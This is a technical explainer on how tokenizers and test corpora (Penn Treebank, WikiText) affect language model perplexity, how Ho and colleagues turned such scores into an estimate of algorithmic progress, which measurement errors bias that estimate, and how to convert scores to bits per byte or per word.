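# Comparing language model perplexity across tokenizers and test corpora when estimating AI progress

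## Perplexity, tokenizers and the standard test corpora

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually followed into a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers have published perplexity scores for models that counted word sequences, for the neural networks that replaced them, and for today's large models. This long record also lets researchers estimate how fast training methods improve. If a newer method reaches the score of an older one with half the computing power, it counts as twice as efficient.

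Perplexity scores are harder to compare across years than within a single paper. Two models in the same paper are usually tested on the same text, split into the same units and scored in the same way. These conditions often differ between models built ten years apart, and some newer models may have been trained on the test text.

### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. Many earlier models used whole words as tokens and could not represent a word outside the vocabulary. Most current tokenizers use pieces of words instead. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a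 chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words are split into several pieces, at worst into single letters. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that with such a tokenizer, a test text can never contain an unknown token.

To score a model, one runs it over a test text and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for that token is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as p shrinks. The average penalty over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

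loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

Each p depends on the tokens before it, so the product of all the p's is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and the total loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The perplexity is the same either way. Developers also minimise loss on the training text when they train a model, as the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains, so perplexity directly measures what training optimises.

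Perplexity can be read as a number of choices. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a toy language with three colour words. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the sequence "red red red red blue", because it gives four of the five words a high probability.

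To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a model with a word-level tokenizer is tested on "The lighthouse keeper slept". Given the words before each one, it assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "The", 0.001 to "lighthouse", 0.5 to "keeper" and 0.02 to "slept". Their product is 0.000002, or one in 500,000. The penalties, which are the negative natural logs of the four probabilities, are 1.61, 6.91, 0.69 and 3.91 nats, for a total of 13.12. Dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 3.28 nats per token, and exp(3.28) gives a perplexity of about 26.6.

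Suppose a second model assigns the sentence the same probability as the first model did, but its tokenizer splits "lighthouse" into "light" and "house", and "keeper" into "keep" and "er".

| Word | Whole-word token | Loss (nats) | Finer tokens | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| lighthouse | 0.001 | 6.91 | light 0.004, house 0.25 | 5.52 + 1.39 |
| keeper | 0.5 | 0.69 | keep 0.625, er 0.8 | 0.47 + 0.22 |
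| slept | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Total | 0.000002 | 13.12 | 0.000002 | 13.12 |
| Divided by number of tokens | 4 tokens | 3.28 | 6 tokens | 2.19 |
| Perplexity | | 26.6 | | 8.9 |

The second model predicts the sentence no better than the first, yet its perplexity is a third as high. The total loss has not moved; only the number of tokens that share it has. (Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which gives bits per byte, gets round this particular problem.)

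Real tokenizers differ less than this, but enough to distort comparisons. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran models from several families on the same test corpus. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer produced 288,768 tokens, and the Mixtral tokenizer produced 328,704, or 13.8% more. Because of such differences, Jurafsky and Martin state that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

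Perplexity also depends on the text. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, warn that it can exceed 1,000 on a hard task, with little training data and a large vocabulary, and commonly stays below 100 on an easy one. They also object to reporting progress as a percentage cut in perplexity, because a 20% cut reduces the loss by 4.8% for a model that started at a perplexity of 100 but by only 3.6% for one that started at 500. The loss falls by about 0.22 nats in both cases, which is one reason to use the loss when comparing models across a wide range of perplexities.

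When the text and vocabulary are the same, differences in perplexity come from the models. Jurafsky and Martin compare three simple models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. The first ignores context, the second uses the preceding word, and the third uses the preceding two. On the same 1.5 million words of test text, their perplexities are 962, 170 and 109, respectively.

### Penn Treebank

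Comparing models therefore first requires a shared test text. For many years the usual choice was the Penn Treebank, which linguists at the University of Pennsylvania had built for research on grammar and for automatic parsers. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports that the project labelled over 4.5 million words of American English by part of speech between 1989 and 1992, and marked the grammatical structure of more than half of them. About 3.1 million tokens came from Dow Jones newswire stories and 1.2 million from the older Brown Corpus, and the rest included scientific abstracts, IBM manuals and gardening bulletins.

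Language modellers used only the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a little over a million words. Mikolov and colleagues give the split that became standard, with sections 0 to 20 for training, 21 and 22 for validation (tuning the model's settings), and 23 and 24 for the final test.

Most papers use "Penn Treebank" to mean a heavily simplified version that Mikolov and co-authors prepared in 2010. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), they put every word in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N, turned line breaks into an end-of-sentence symbol and removed all other punctuation. The last point is not quite right, since the paper's own examples from the corpus still have dollar signs, as in "the federal government has had to pump in $ N billion", and the full stops of abbreviations. Contractions are split into two parts,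 such as "do" and "n't", because the original annotators labelled each part separately.

Replacing rare words affects scores more than any other change. The vocabulary holds the 10,000 most frequent words, and an unknown-word symbol replaces all others, which make up 4.8% of the tokens. Those positions become easier to predict because the model only has to predict the symbol, whose probability is the sum over all the words it might stand for, rather than a particular surname or company name. The words that follow become harder to predict because the model cannot use the hidden word as a clue. The score therefore applies to a simplified text and does not carry over to the newspaper as printed.

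A character-level model can spell any word, so it doesn't need a vocabulary limit or an unknown-word symbol. The character-level version of the corpus still keeps the 10,000-word limit and the symbol. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) calls this odd and a vast simplification of the task, since a model has to learn only the spellings of the words on that short list.

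### WikiText-2 and WikiText-103

Merity and colleagues, then at the Salesforce company MetaMind, released WikiText in 2016 because they thought Penn Treebank was too small and too unlike real language. The larger alternatives either had restrictive licences or, like the One Billion Word Benchmark, had shuffled sentences, so a model could not improve its predictions by remembering earlier paragraphs. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" (23,805) or "Featured" (4,790), each with its text in the original order.

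WikiText retains capital letters, punctuation and numbers, but it is an edited version of Wikipedia's text. It omits sections that consist mainly of lists, replaces mathematical formulae with a symbol, and splits numbers at the comma, so that 8,600 becomes three tokens. It also replaces any word that occurs fewer than three times with the unknown-word symbol. It follows the file format and conventions of Penn Treebank so that researchers could run their existing software on it.

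WikiText comes in two sizes. WikiText-103 contains all the articles and is named for its 103 million training tokens. WikiText-2 has 600 training articles and about two million tokens.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wall Street Journal | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation tokens | 73,761 | 217,646 | 217,646 |
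| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Unknown-word symbols | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same 60 validation articles and the same 60 test articles, but with different vocabularies. A word that appears in full in the WikiText-103 test file may be replaced by an unknown-word symbol in the WikiText-2 file. The two tests therefore differ for a model that predicts whole words, and so does its training, because the WikiText-103 training set is about fifty times as large. The tests are identical for a pretrained model that reads the articles with the rare words restored. The three benchmarks therefore use only two distinct test texts, one from a newspaper and one from an encyclopedia, with 328,000 tokens in total.

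### Why the same corpora lasted

Penn Treebank became a standard test corpus because researchers agreed early on how to use it. Mikolov and colleagues noted in 2011 that numerous researchers had used exactly the same training, validation and test data with the same 10,000-word vocabulary, which they called "quite rare" in the field. This let them compare over a dozen techniques in one table. A model that counted five-word sequences had a perplexity of 141.2, a recurrent neural network (which reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward) scored 124.7, and a blend of many models reached 79.4. Merity and colleagues collected later scores, including 78.4 in 2014 for a single large LSTM, a recurrent network with a more durable memory, and 70.9 in 2016 for their own model.

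Even in this orderly series, the results were not all obtained in the same way. Some of the networks in the 2011 comparison continued training on the test text during evaluation. For one version of the blend, which scored 83.5, the researchers chose the weight of each model to minimise perplexity on the test set itself. They argued that the validation and test texts were so similar that tuning on the validation text would have given almost the same weights, which is plausible. But a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the weights were tuned on the test set.

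An author who leaves out a benchmark with such a history can't compare results with everyone else's. For example, *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (2017), which introduces a model that can spell new words and reuse them, reports a score on Penn Treebank for fair comparison with earlier work. It acknowledges that a corpus stripped of its rare words is not expected to show the model's benefit. Penn Treebank's small size probably also helped keep it in use. When Merity and colleagues tried a large LSTM on WikiText-2, the smaller of the two new corpora, their graphics card ran out of memory, likely because of the bigger vocabulary. As late as 2024, *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* still described Penn Treebank as the standard dataset for evaluating language models.

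The continued use of these corpora makes them valuable for measuring progress over a long period. Newer benchmarks may be better tests, but they lack scores for models from 2012. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) chose WikiText and Penn Treebank because both had scores for old and new models, and fitted a regression to the scores of about 231 models to estimate how quickly training had become more efficient.

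Models are still tested on WikiText-2, but their training data and the units they predict have changed. In 2016, the best model that Merity and colleagues tried on it had a perplexity of 80.8; Taylor and McCoy report 2.8 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 2016 model was trained on two million words from the same corpus and predicted whole words, with a symbol for rare ones. Llama predicts pieces of words, and developers train models of its kind on web text, where the test articles are freely available. Llama is without doubt the better model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of scoring over the years, though they think the improvements are too large for this to explain them. It is still unclear how much of a newer model's lower score comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

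## How perplexity scores are turned into a rate of progress

Newer language models have lower perplexity partly because they are larger and trained on more text, and partly because developers train them with better methods. An estimate of algorithmic progress has to isolate the effect of the methods. This effect is usually measured in terms of compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. If methods become twice as efficient in a year, that year's algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute.

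The most direct way to measure the rate of progress is to pick a reference model and find later models with about the same perplexity. In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues used this method and found that the compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Nvidia's Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months. Because the result depends heavily on the reference model, and few later models have close to the same perplexity as any given one, they based their main estimate on a single equation fitted to all the models at once.

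### The data

Ho and colleagues found about 410 models with a token-level perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, drawing on 226 papers. They scored 25 models themselves with public evaluation software and used the published scores for the rest. The equation also needs each model's publication date, number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and training dataset size, all of which were available for about 370 models.

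The analysis covered 231 models. The researchers left out models that look up text while predicting, compressed models and models trained to imitate a larger one, because they expected these to respond differently to scale. They also kept at most three models per paper, so that a few papers would not dominate. A little under half of the 231 are transformers, the architecture behind current models, and most of the rest are recurrent networks.

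They tried to select scores that different papers had measured in roughly comparable ways, but they could not check this because the papers often omitted the details of the evaluation.

### The equation

The starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

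loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink. With β = 0.04, for example, doubling the data cuts the third term by 2.7%.

This law describes a fixed training method. To include progress, Ho and colleagues treat a newer model as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. These "effective" quantities grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted in years from a reference year Y₀:

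effective N = N × exp(g_N (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × exp(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Putting them into the scaling law gives the equation to fit:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × exp(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × exp(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

The year terms α_year and β_year measure how fast loss falls each year among models with the same number of parameters and amount of data. Each term is an exponent multiplied by a growth rate, so α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D.

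Each benchmark has its own values for the constants A and B, while all three share the exponents and year terms. Newspaper text may be harder to predict than encyclopedia text, and a test with a vocabulary of 10,000 words differs from one with 268,000. The separate constants account for such differences if the differences affect all scores on a benchmark in the same way.

Ho and colleagues set E to zero because their data could not be used to estimate it reliably. As a check, they estimated E along with the other parameters, and the result changed only from 8.4 to 8.8 months per doubling. This is weaker support for setting E to zero than it seems, because the fitted value of E for WikiText-103 was zero to three decimal places, so the check compared two nearly identical equations.

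They chose the final form of the equation from 15 versions, which differed, for example, in whether each benchmark had its own exponents. They tried each version with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which made 90 candidates. They compared the candidates by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all the models but one, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for every model. A slightly more complex version had the lowest error, but they chose one that did almost as well and gives a single rate for all three benchmarks.

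The preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. Its mean squared error is about 0.048, so its typical error is 0.22 nats, or about a quarter of a model's perplexity. The researchers estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. The trend therefore appears only when averaged over many models, and a small error shared by many scores can matter more than a large error in one.

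### From coefficients to a doubling time

Effective data has doubled when exp(g_D × t) = 2, so the doubling time t is ln 2 divided by g_D. Since g_D is the year term divided by the exponent, the doubling time is

t = ln 2 × exponent / year term

The same formula applies to parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates for parameters and data. The March 2024 coefficients give these results:

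| | Exponent | Year term | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.059 | 11.8 years |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.900 | 9.2 months |
| Compute | | | 0.959 | 8.7 months |

Ho and colleagues report a doubling time of 8.4 months, rather than the 8.7 months that the rounded coefficients imply. Their figure is the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of their models, so the two values need not match.

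The estimated rate of progress depends on the data exponent as much as on the year term. Better methods cut the data term of the loss by 3.5% in a year. Doubling the data cuts it by 2.7%, so a year of better methods is equivalent to about 1.3 doublings. If the exponent were twice as large, doubling the data would cut the term by about twice as much, and the same yearly improvement would be equivalent to only 0.65 doublings. An error in the estimated benefit of more data therefore makes the rate of progress wrong, even if the yearly improvement is right.

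The evidence is poor for the split the table seems to show, in which nearly all progress came from better use of data. The 95% intervals for both year terms include zero (−0.058 to 0.032 for parameters and −0.002 to 0.080 for data). When one term is high in a resample, the other tends to be low, so the combined rate varies less than either part.

### The published results

Ho and colleagues rechecked the data, corrected errors, and published a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later in 2024. The corrections shortened the preferred equation's doubling time by more than two months. The new coefficients are 0.083 and −0.001 for parameters and 0.030 and 0.038 for data, which imply a doubling time of about 6.6 months. The median over resamples is 6.1 months.

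| | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 90% interval | | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Several equations pooled | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 90% interval | | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives the main result as about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, but at one point the main text labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval.

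The researchers also changed how they pooled results. In March they pooled the ten candidates with the best cross-validation results, several of which could be the same equation with different regularization. For NeurIPS they pooled the best candidate for each form of the equation, so the interval better reflects how much the results vary between forms.

A difference of a month or two in doubling time compounds over the years. If effective compute doubles every 7.5 months, it grows by a factor of about 22,000 in nine years, which is the figure Ho and colleagues give for 2014 to 2023. The factor is about 7,400 if doubling takes 8.4 months and over 200,000 if it takes 6.1 months. Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observe a gain as large as 22,000 in their data.

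The estimate also depends on how training data is defined. The main estimate uses the size of the dataset, however many times the model trained on it. In the NeurIPS version, four alternatives that count repeated passes in some way give median estimates between 1.7 and 5.8 months, and one of their intervals includes negative values. The researchers are sceptical of counting repeats in full, since some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes and later passes improve a model much less.

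The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without certain innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. They estimate from the literature that others add less than another factor of ten, so small models gained far less than 22,000-fold. However, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9 times at an easy target loss to 29 times at a harder one. If a method's benefit grows with compute, and developers use more compute every year, some of the trend in the year terms may come from scale.

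Ho and colleagues' data do not rule this out. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, an equation with separate exponents for transformers predicted held-out models slightly better than the preferred equation, with a squared error of 0.044 against 0.047. However, Gundlach and colleagues experimented only on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their account of progress at larger scales relies on extrapolation.

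### Which measurement errors bias the rate

The perplexity scores may be wrong even if the equation is right. How an error affects the estimated rate of progress depends on what the error is correlated with, as a hypothetical example with four models shows.

Suppose that loss falls by 0.1 nats with every doubling of training data and by another 0.1 nats with every year of better methods. A year of progress then lowers loss as much as one doubling of data, so the true doubling time is 12 months. The example has four models, two from 2018 and two from 2022, all with the same number of parameters and tested on the same benchmark. In each year, one model has a small dataset and the other has one 16 times as large (four doublings). The table shows the results of a least-squares fit to the correct scores and to five sets of wrong ones.

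| Scores | 2018 small | 2018 large | 2022 small | 2022 large | Gain per data doubling | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 12.0 months |
| All 0.1 too low | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 12.0 months |
| 2022 small 0.1 too high | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 15.4 months |
| 2022 small 0.1 too low | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.088 | 0.113 | 9.3 months |
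| Both 2022 models 0.1 too low | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 9.6 months |
| Both large models 0.1 too low | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 15.0 months |

An error shared by all the scores changes only the constant, so it does not affect the estimated rate of progress. With several benchmarks, the same is true of an error shared by all the scores on one benchmark.

A random error in a single score can move the estimate either way. If the score for the small 2022 model is equally likely to be too high or too low, the estimate is equally likely to be 15.4 or 9.3 months. Over hundreds of models, such errors mostly cancel out, though they still widen the interval around the estimate.

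Measurement errors don't cancel out if they vary with a model's year or size. If researchers in 2022 score their models 0.1 nats more generously than researchers did in 2018, the difference looks like an extra year of progress. Four years of progress then look like five, and the estimated doubling time falls to 9.6 months. If the large models get the generous scores instead, the estimated yearly gain remains correct, but the benefit of more data is overestimated. A year of progress then appears to be worth fewer doublings of data, and the estimated doubling time rises to 15 months. This could happen if larger training sets were more likely to contain the test text.

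Newer models also tend to have more data, so these two errors can look alike. Suppose that 2018 had nine small models and one large one, that 2022 had one small and nine large, and that every large model's score is 0.1 nats too low. The average error grows from 0.01 nats in 2018 to 0.09 in 2022, but there is no drift among models with equal amounts of data. The fit again gives 15 months, which understates progress, although someone who plotted the errors by year might expect the drift to exaggerate it.

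The general rule follows from how least squares works. Take the error in each score (the reported loss minus the correct loss) and fit it to the same variables as the loss itself:

error = constant + c_D × doublings of data + c_Y × years + remainder

The estimated gain per doubling of data is the true gain minus c_D, and the estimated gain per year is the true gain minus c_Y. The remainder adds only noise. The full equation also includes the number of parameters and the benchmark, so measurement drift biases the year term only if the error still changes with date after accounting for parameters, data size and benchmark. This rule is exact for a linear equation, and it holds approximately for the sum of two exponentials that Ho and colleagues fitted if the errors are small.

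They put the condition more loosely: inconsistent evaluations cause bias if they "systematically change over time". But an error can change over time without affecting the year term, as in the example with twenty models. The rate can also be distorted by errors that have no trend over time. Suppose the typical dataset doubles in size every year, and each score is 0.025 nats too low for every doubling by which the model's dataset exceeds that year's typical size, and 0.025 nats too high for every doubling below it. The errors average zero in every year, but the estimated gain per doubling of data rises to 0.125 nats, the gain per year falls to 0.075, and the doubling time becomes 20 months.

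*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) works out this last case for a different hidden quantity, which is how far a lab's methods are ahead of or behind those of other labs in the same year. The algebra is the same as for an error in the score. If labs with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if those labs use less data because they don't need the extra data to compete.

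To gauge the size of the effect, Whitfill simulated losses using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between hidden quality and data size lowered the average estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These figures depend on how much labs differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

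Some evidence suggests that the data exponent is wrong. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put it at around 0.37, about nine times the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues found. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overstated progress by a similar factor, but warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of their data, since most of their models used amounts of compute at which curves with high and low exponents have similar slopes.

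Leaving out the irreducible loss probably explains part of the gap too. A given improvement is a smaller percentage of the total loss than of the reducible part, so setting E to zero lowers the exponent. But it also lowers the year term in about the same proportion, and the doubling time depends only on the ratio of the two. To the extent that this causes the gap, the error in the rate is much smaller than a factor of nine.

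Ho and colleagues think drift in scoring practices is too small to explain the trend, because the average practice would have to change enough to lower perplexity by nearly 10% every year. They checked the effect of vocabulary size and roughly estimated that of context length, but they did not rescore the older models under common conditions, so the size of the drift among models with equal resources remains unmeasured.

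Even random errors in the recorded size of the training data cause bias, because they weaken the measured relationship between data and loss and pull the exponent towards zero. Since newer models tend to have more data, part of the benefit of that data then shows up in the year term. A lower exponent and a higher year term both shorten the estimated doubling time, which makes progress look faster than it was.

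## Converting scores to bits per byte, character or word

Loss per subword token is lower than loss per word, so a dataset that mixes the two makes newer models, which mostly predict subword tokens, look better than they are. If a paper gives enough information, simple arithmetic can convert its scores to a common unit and remove this error.

### The total loss

Both models in the lighthouse example gave the sentence the same probability, so they had the same total loss, 13.12 nats, despite their different perplexities. Dividing that total by a length that does not depend on the tokenizer gives them the same score. One such length is the number of bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) notes that the byte count is a property of the text, while the token count depends on the tokenizer. The sentence has 27 bytes, so both models score 0.70 bits per byte.

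In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), Sabrina Mielke and co-authors made an early case for comparing total bits. To find which of 69 languages are hardest to predict, they trained and tested models on translations of the same texts, such as the Bible and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Words and characters carry different amounts of information in different languages, so averages per word or per character don't compare languages fairly. They therefore compared the total number of bits each model needed for the same content. They required models that can spell any word, because an unknown-word symbol hides part of the text.

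When the text is in one language, any denominator works as long as it is the same for every model. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) follows Mielke in dividing the total loss by the number of words, whichever tokenizer a model uses. The result is approximate because a model also assigns some probability to other ways of splitting the same text into tokens.

### The procedure

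The conversion has three steps:

1. Recover the total loss by multiplying the number of tokens by the natural logarithm of the perplexity.
2. Count the bytes, characters or words in the test text, using the same version of the text for every model.
3. Divide the total loss by that count. For a score in bits, divide by ln 2 (about 0.693) as well.

As formulas, with "loss" for the loss in nats per token:

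total loss = tokens × ln(perplexity) = tokens × loss

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

bits per character = (tokens / characters) × loss / ln 2

word-level perplexity = exp((tokens / words) × loss)

A score in bits per byte converts directly to a word-level perplexity:

word-level perplexity = 2^(bits per byte × bytes / words)

These formulas have hardly changed over the years. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) gives the last one, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the bits-per-byte formula to compare tokenizers on a mixed set of documents, including some from WikiText-103.

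skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a blog tutorial, has an example with the largest GPT-2 model and enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia download. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the file into 29.0 million tokens, and the model's average loss on random samples is 2.428 nats per token. The score is therefore 0.290 × 2.428 / 0.693, or 1.016 bits per byte.

*Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (Krause, Murray and colleagues, 2016) gives all the figures needed to convert bits per byte to word-level perplexity. Its network predicts one byte at a time and scores 1.2649 bits per byte on the WikiText-2 test file. The file has 1,256,449 bytes and 245,569 words, or 5.1165 bytes per word. Multiplying 1.2649 by 5.1165 gives 6.472 bits per word, which is equivalent to a word-level perplexity of 2^6.472, or 88.8. Krause and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the perplexity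 the model could achieve at predicting words, because a byte-level model must also predict details that a word-level test ignores, such as whether a space or a line break follows a word.

The example also shows why scores in bits per byte need several decimal places. The paper's abstract rounds the score to 1.26, which converts to a perplexity of 87.2 instead of 88.8. Rounding alone changes the log perplexity by almost 0.02 nats.

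Bits per byte is the better unit for comparing results on different texts, because a "word" can mean different things. In WikiText, a comma or full stop is a separate word. For the book corpus PG19, researchers usually count the strings between spaces, with punctuation attached, as *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) does. *MambaByte* (2024) reports 41,289,101 bytes and 6,965,511 words in the PG19 test set, which works out to 5.93 bytes per word. A model that scores exactly one bit per byte would have a word-level perplexity of 35 on WikiText-2 and 61 on PG19.

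Words are a more practical unit for a single benchmark with a long history, such as WikiText or Penn Treebank, because older papers already report perplexity per word and only newer scores need converting.

### Megatron-LM on WikiText-103

Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* (2019) gives both counts needed for a conversion. Its largest model has 8.3 billion parameters and a perplexity of 10.81 on the WikiText-103 test set. The researchers summed the loss over 270,329 subword tokens and divided by the 245,566 word tokens in the original file. That word count is three lower than the one Merity and colleagues published, a difference too small to matter.

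A perplexity of 10.81 per word is ln(10.81), or 2.380 nats per word. Multiplying by 245,566 words gives a total loss of about 584,600 nats, and dividing by 270,329 subwords gives 2.162 nats per subword, or a perplexity of 8.7. The same model therefore has two correct scores on the same text, 0.22 nats apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.1 nats, so confusing the two units would be equivalent to misdating the model by about two years.

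The paper also reports scores for two smaller models, which convert in the same way:

| Parameters | Perplexity per word | Loss per word | Loss per subword | Perplexity per subword | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.31 | 2.961 | 2.689 | 14.7 | 0.27 |
| 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 2.546 | 2.313 | 10.1 | 0.23 |
| 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 2.380 | 2.162 | 8.7 | 0.22 |

The best earlier result that the Nvidia researchers cite is a perplexity of 15.79. Their smallest model scores 19.31 after the conversion, which is worse, but its unconverted score of 14.7 would seem to beat the earlier result.

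The gap is a fixed share of the loss per word, in this case 9.2%, so it shrinks as the models improve. The conversion therefore has to multiply the loss by the ratio of the counts, since subtracting a constant from every subword score would not correct the error.

The same calculation can put one subword model's loss on another model's scale. In Taylor and McCoy's counts, Mixtral's tokenizer produced 1.138 times as many tokens as Llama 3's. Multiplying Mixtral's loss per token by 1.138 gives its loss per Llama 3 token.

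### Units in the GPT-2 paper and in current software

OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), used the same method before Megatron-LM. The researchers computed the log probability of each benchmark's whole dataset and divided it by the number of "canonical units", the units earlier papers on that benchmark had used. These were words for WikiText and Penn Treebank, bytes for enwik8, and characters for text8, a simplified Wikipedia text. The largest GPT-2's perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103 is therefore a word-level score, although the model predicts pieces of words. The researchers also reversed some of the benchmarks' preprocessing before scoring, in a way that let them assign the probability to the original text.

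Many researchers now use EleutherAI's open-source evaluation harness. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), it prints word-level perplexity, byte-level perplexity and bits per byte. All three come from the same total loss, and byte-level perplexity is 2 to the power of the bits per byte. None is calculated per token, so they are not directly comparable with the loss a developer records during training.

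Reporting a score in several units also lets readers check how it was computed. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of the word-level perplexity by the bits per byte gives the number of bytes per word that the software used. For Krause and colleagues' result, this is 6.47 / 1.2649, or 5.12, which matches the test file. A clearly different value means someone used another version of the text or counted its words differently.

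### How conversions go wrong

A conversion multiplies the loss by a ratio of two counts, so a 1% error in either count changes the loss by about 1%. At a perplexity of 20, that change is 0.03 nats, more than a quarter of the yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. Most of these errors produce scores that still look plausible.

**Mixed units.** Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a standard guide to the calculation, reports a perplexity of 19.44 for the second-largest GPT-2 model on WikiText-2 and describes this as about the same as the 19.93 in the GPT-2 paper. But the first score is per token and the second is per word, as skeptric points out. At Megatron-LM's ratio of 1.10 subwords per word, 19.44 per token would be about 26 per word. The scores match by coincidence, probably because differences in preprocessing and context offset the difference in units. A match with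 a published score therefore does not prove that the units are the same.

**Missing or borrowed token counts.** Without the token count, the total loss is unknown, and a count from another paper may not fit. The documentation for *Megatron-11b*, a model in Facebook's fairseq toolkit, converts a perplexity of 8.46 per subword to 10.54 per word. It uses a count of 270,847 subwords for the WikiText-103 test set, 518 more than Nvidia's count for the same set, perhaps because the two teams restored the original spacing and punctuation differently. With Nvidia's count, the result would be 10.49. That error is small, but a ratio taken from a different kind of text can be far off, so the average number of bytes per token in a general corpus can't replace a count on the test text. For example, the tokenizer of the Chinese model family Qwen splits every number into single digits, and *How Many Bytes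 Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that digits make up 4.7% of its tokens on English web pages and 14.9% on mathematics.

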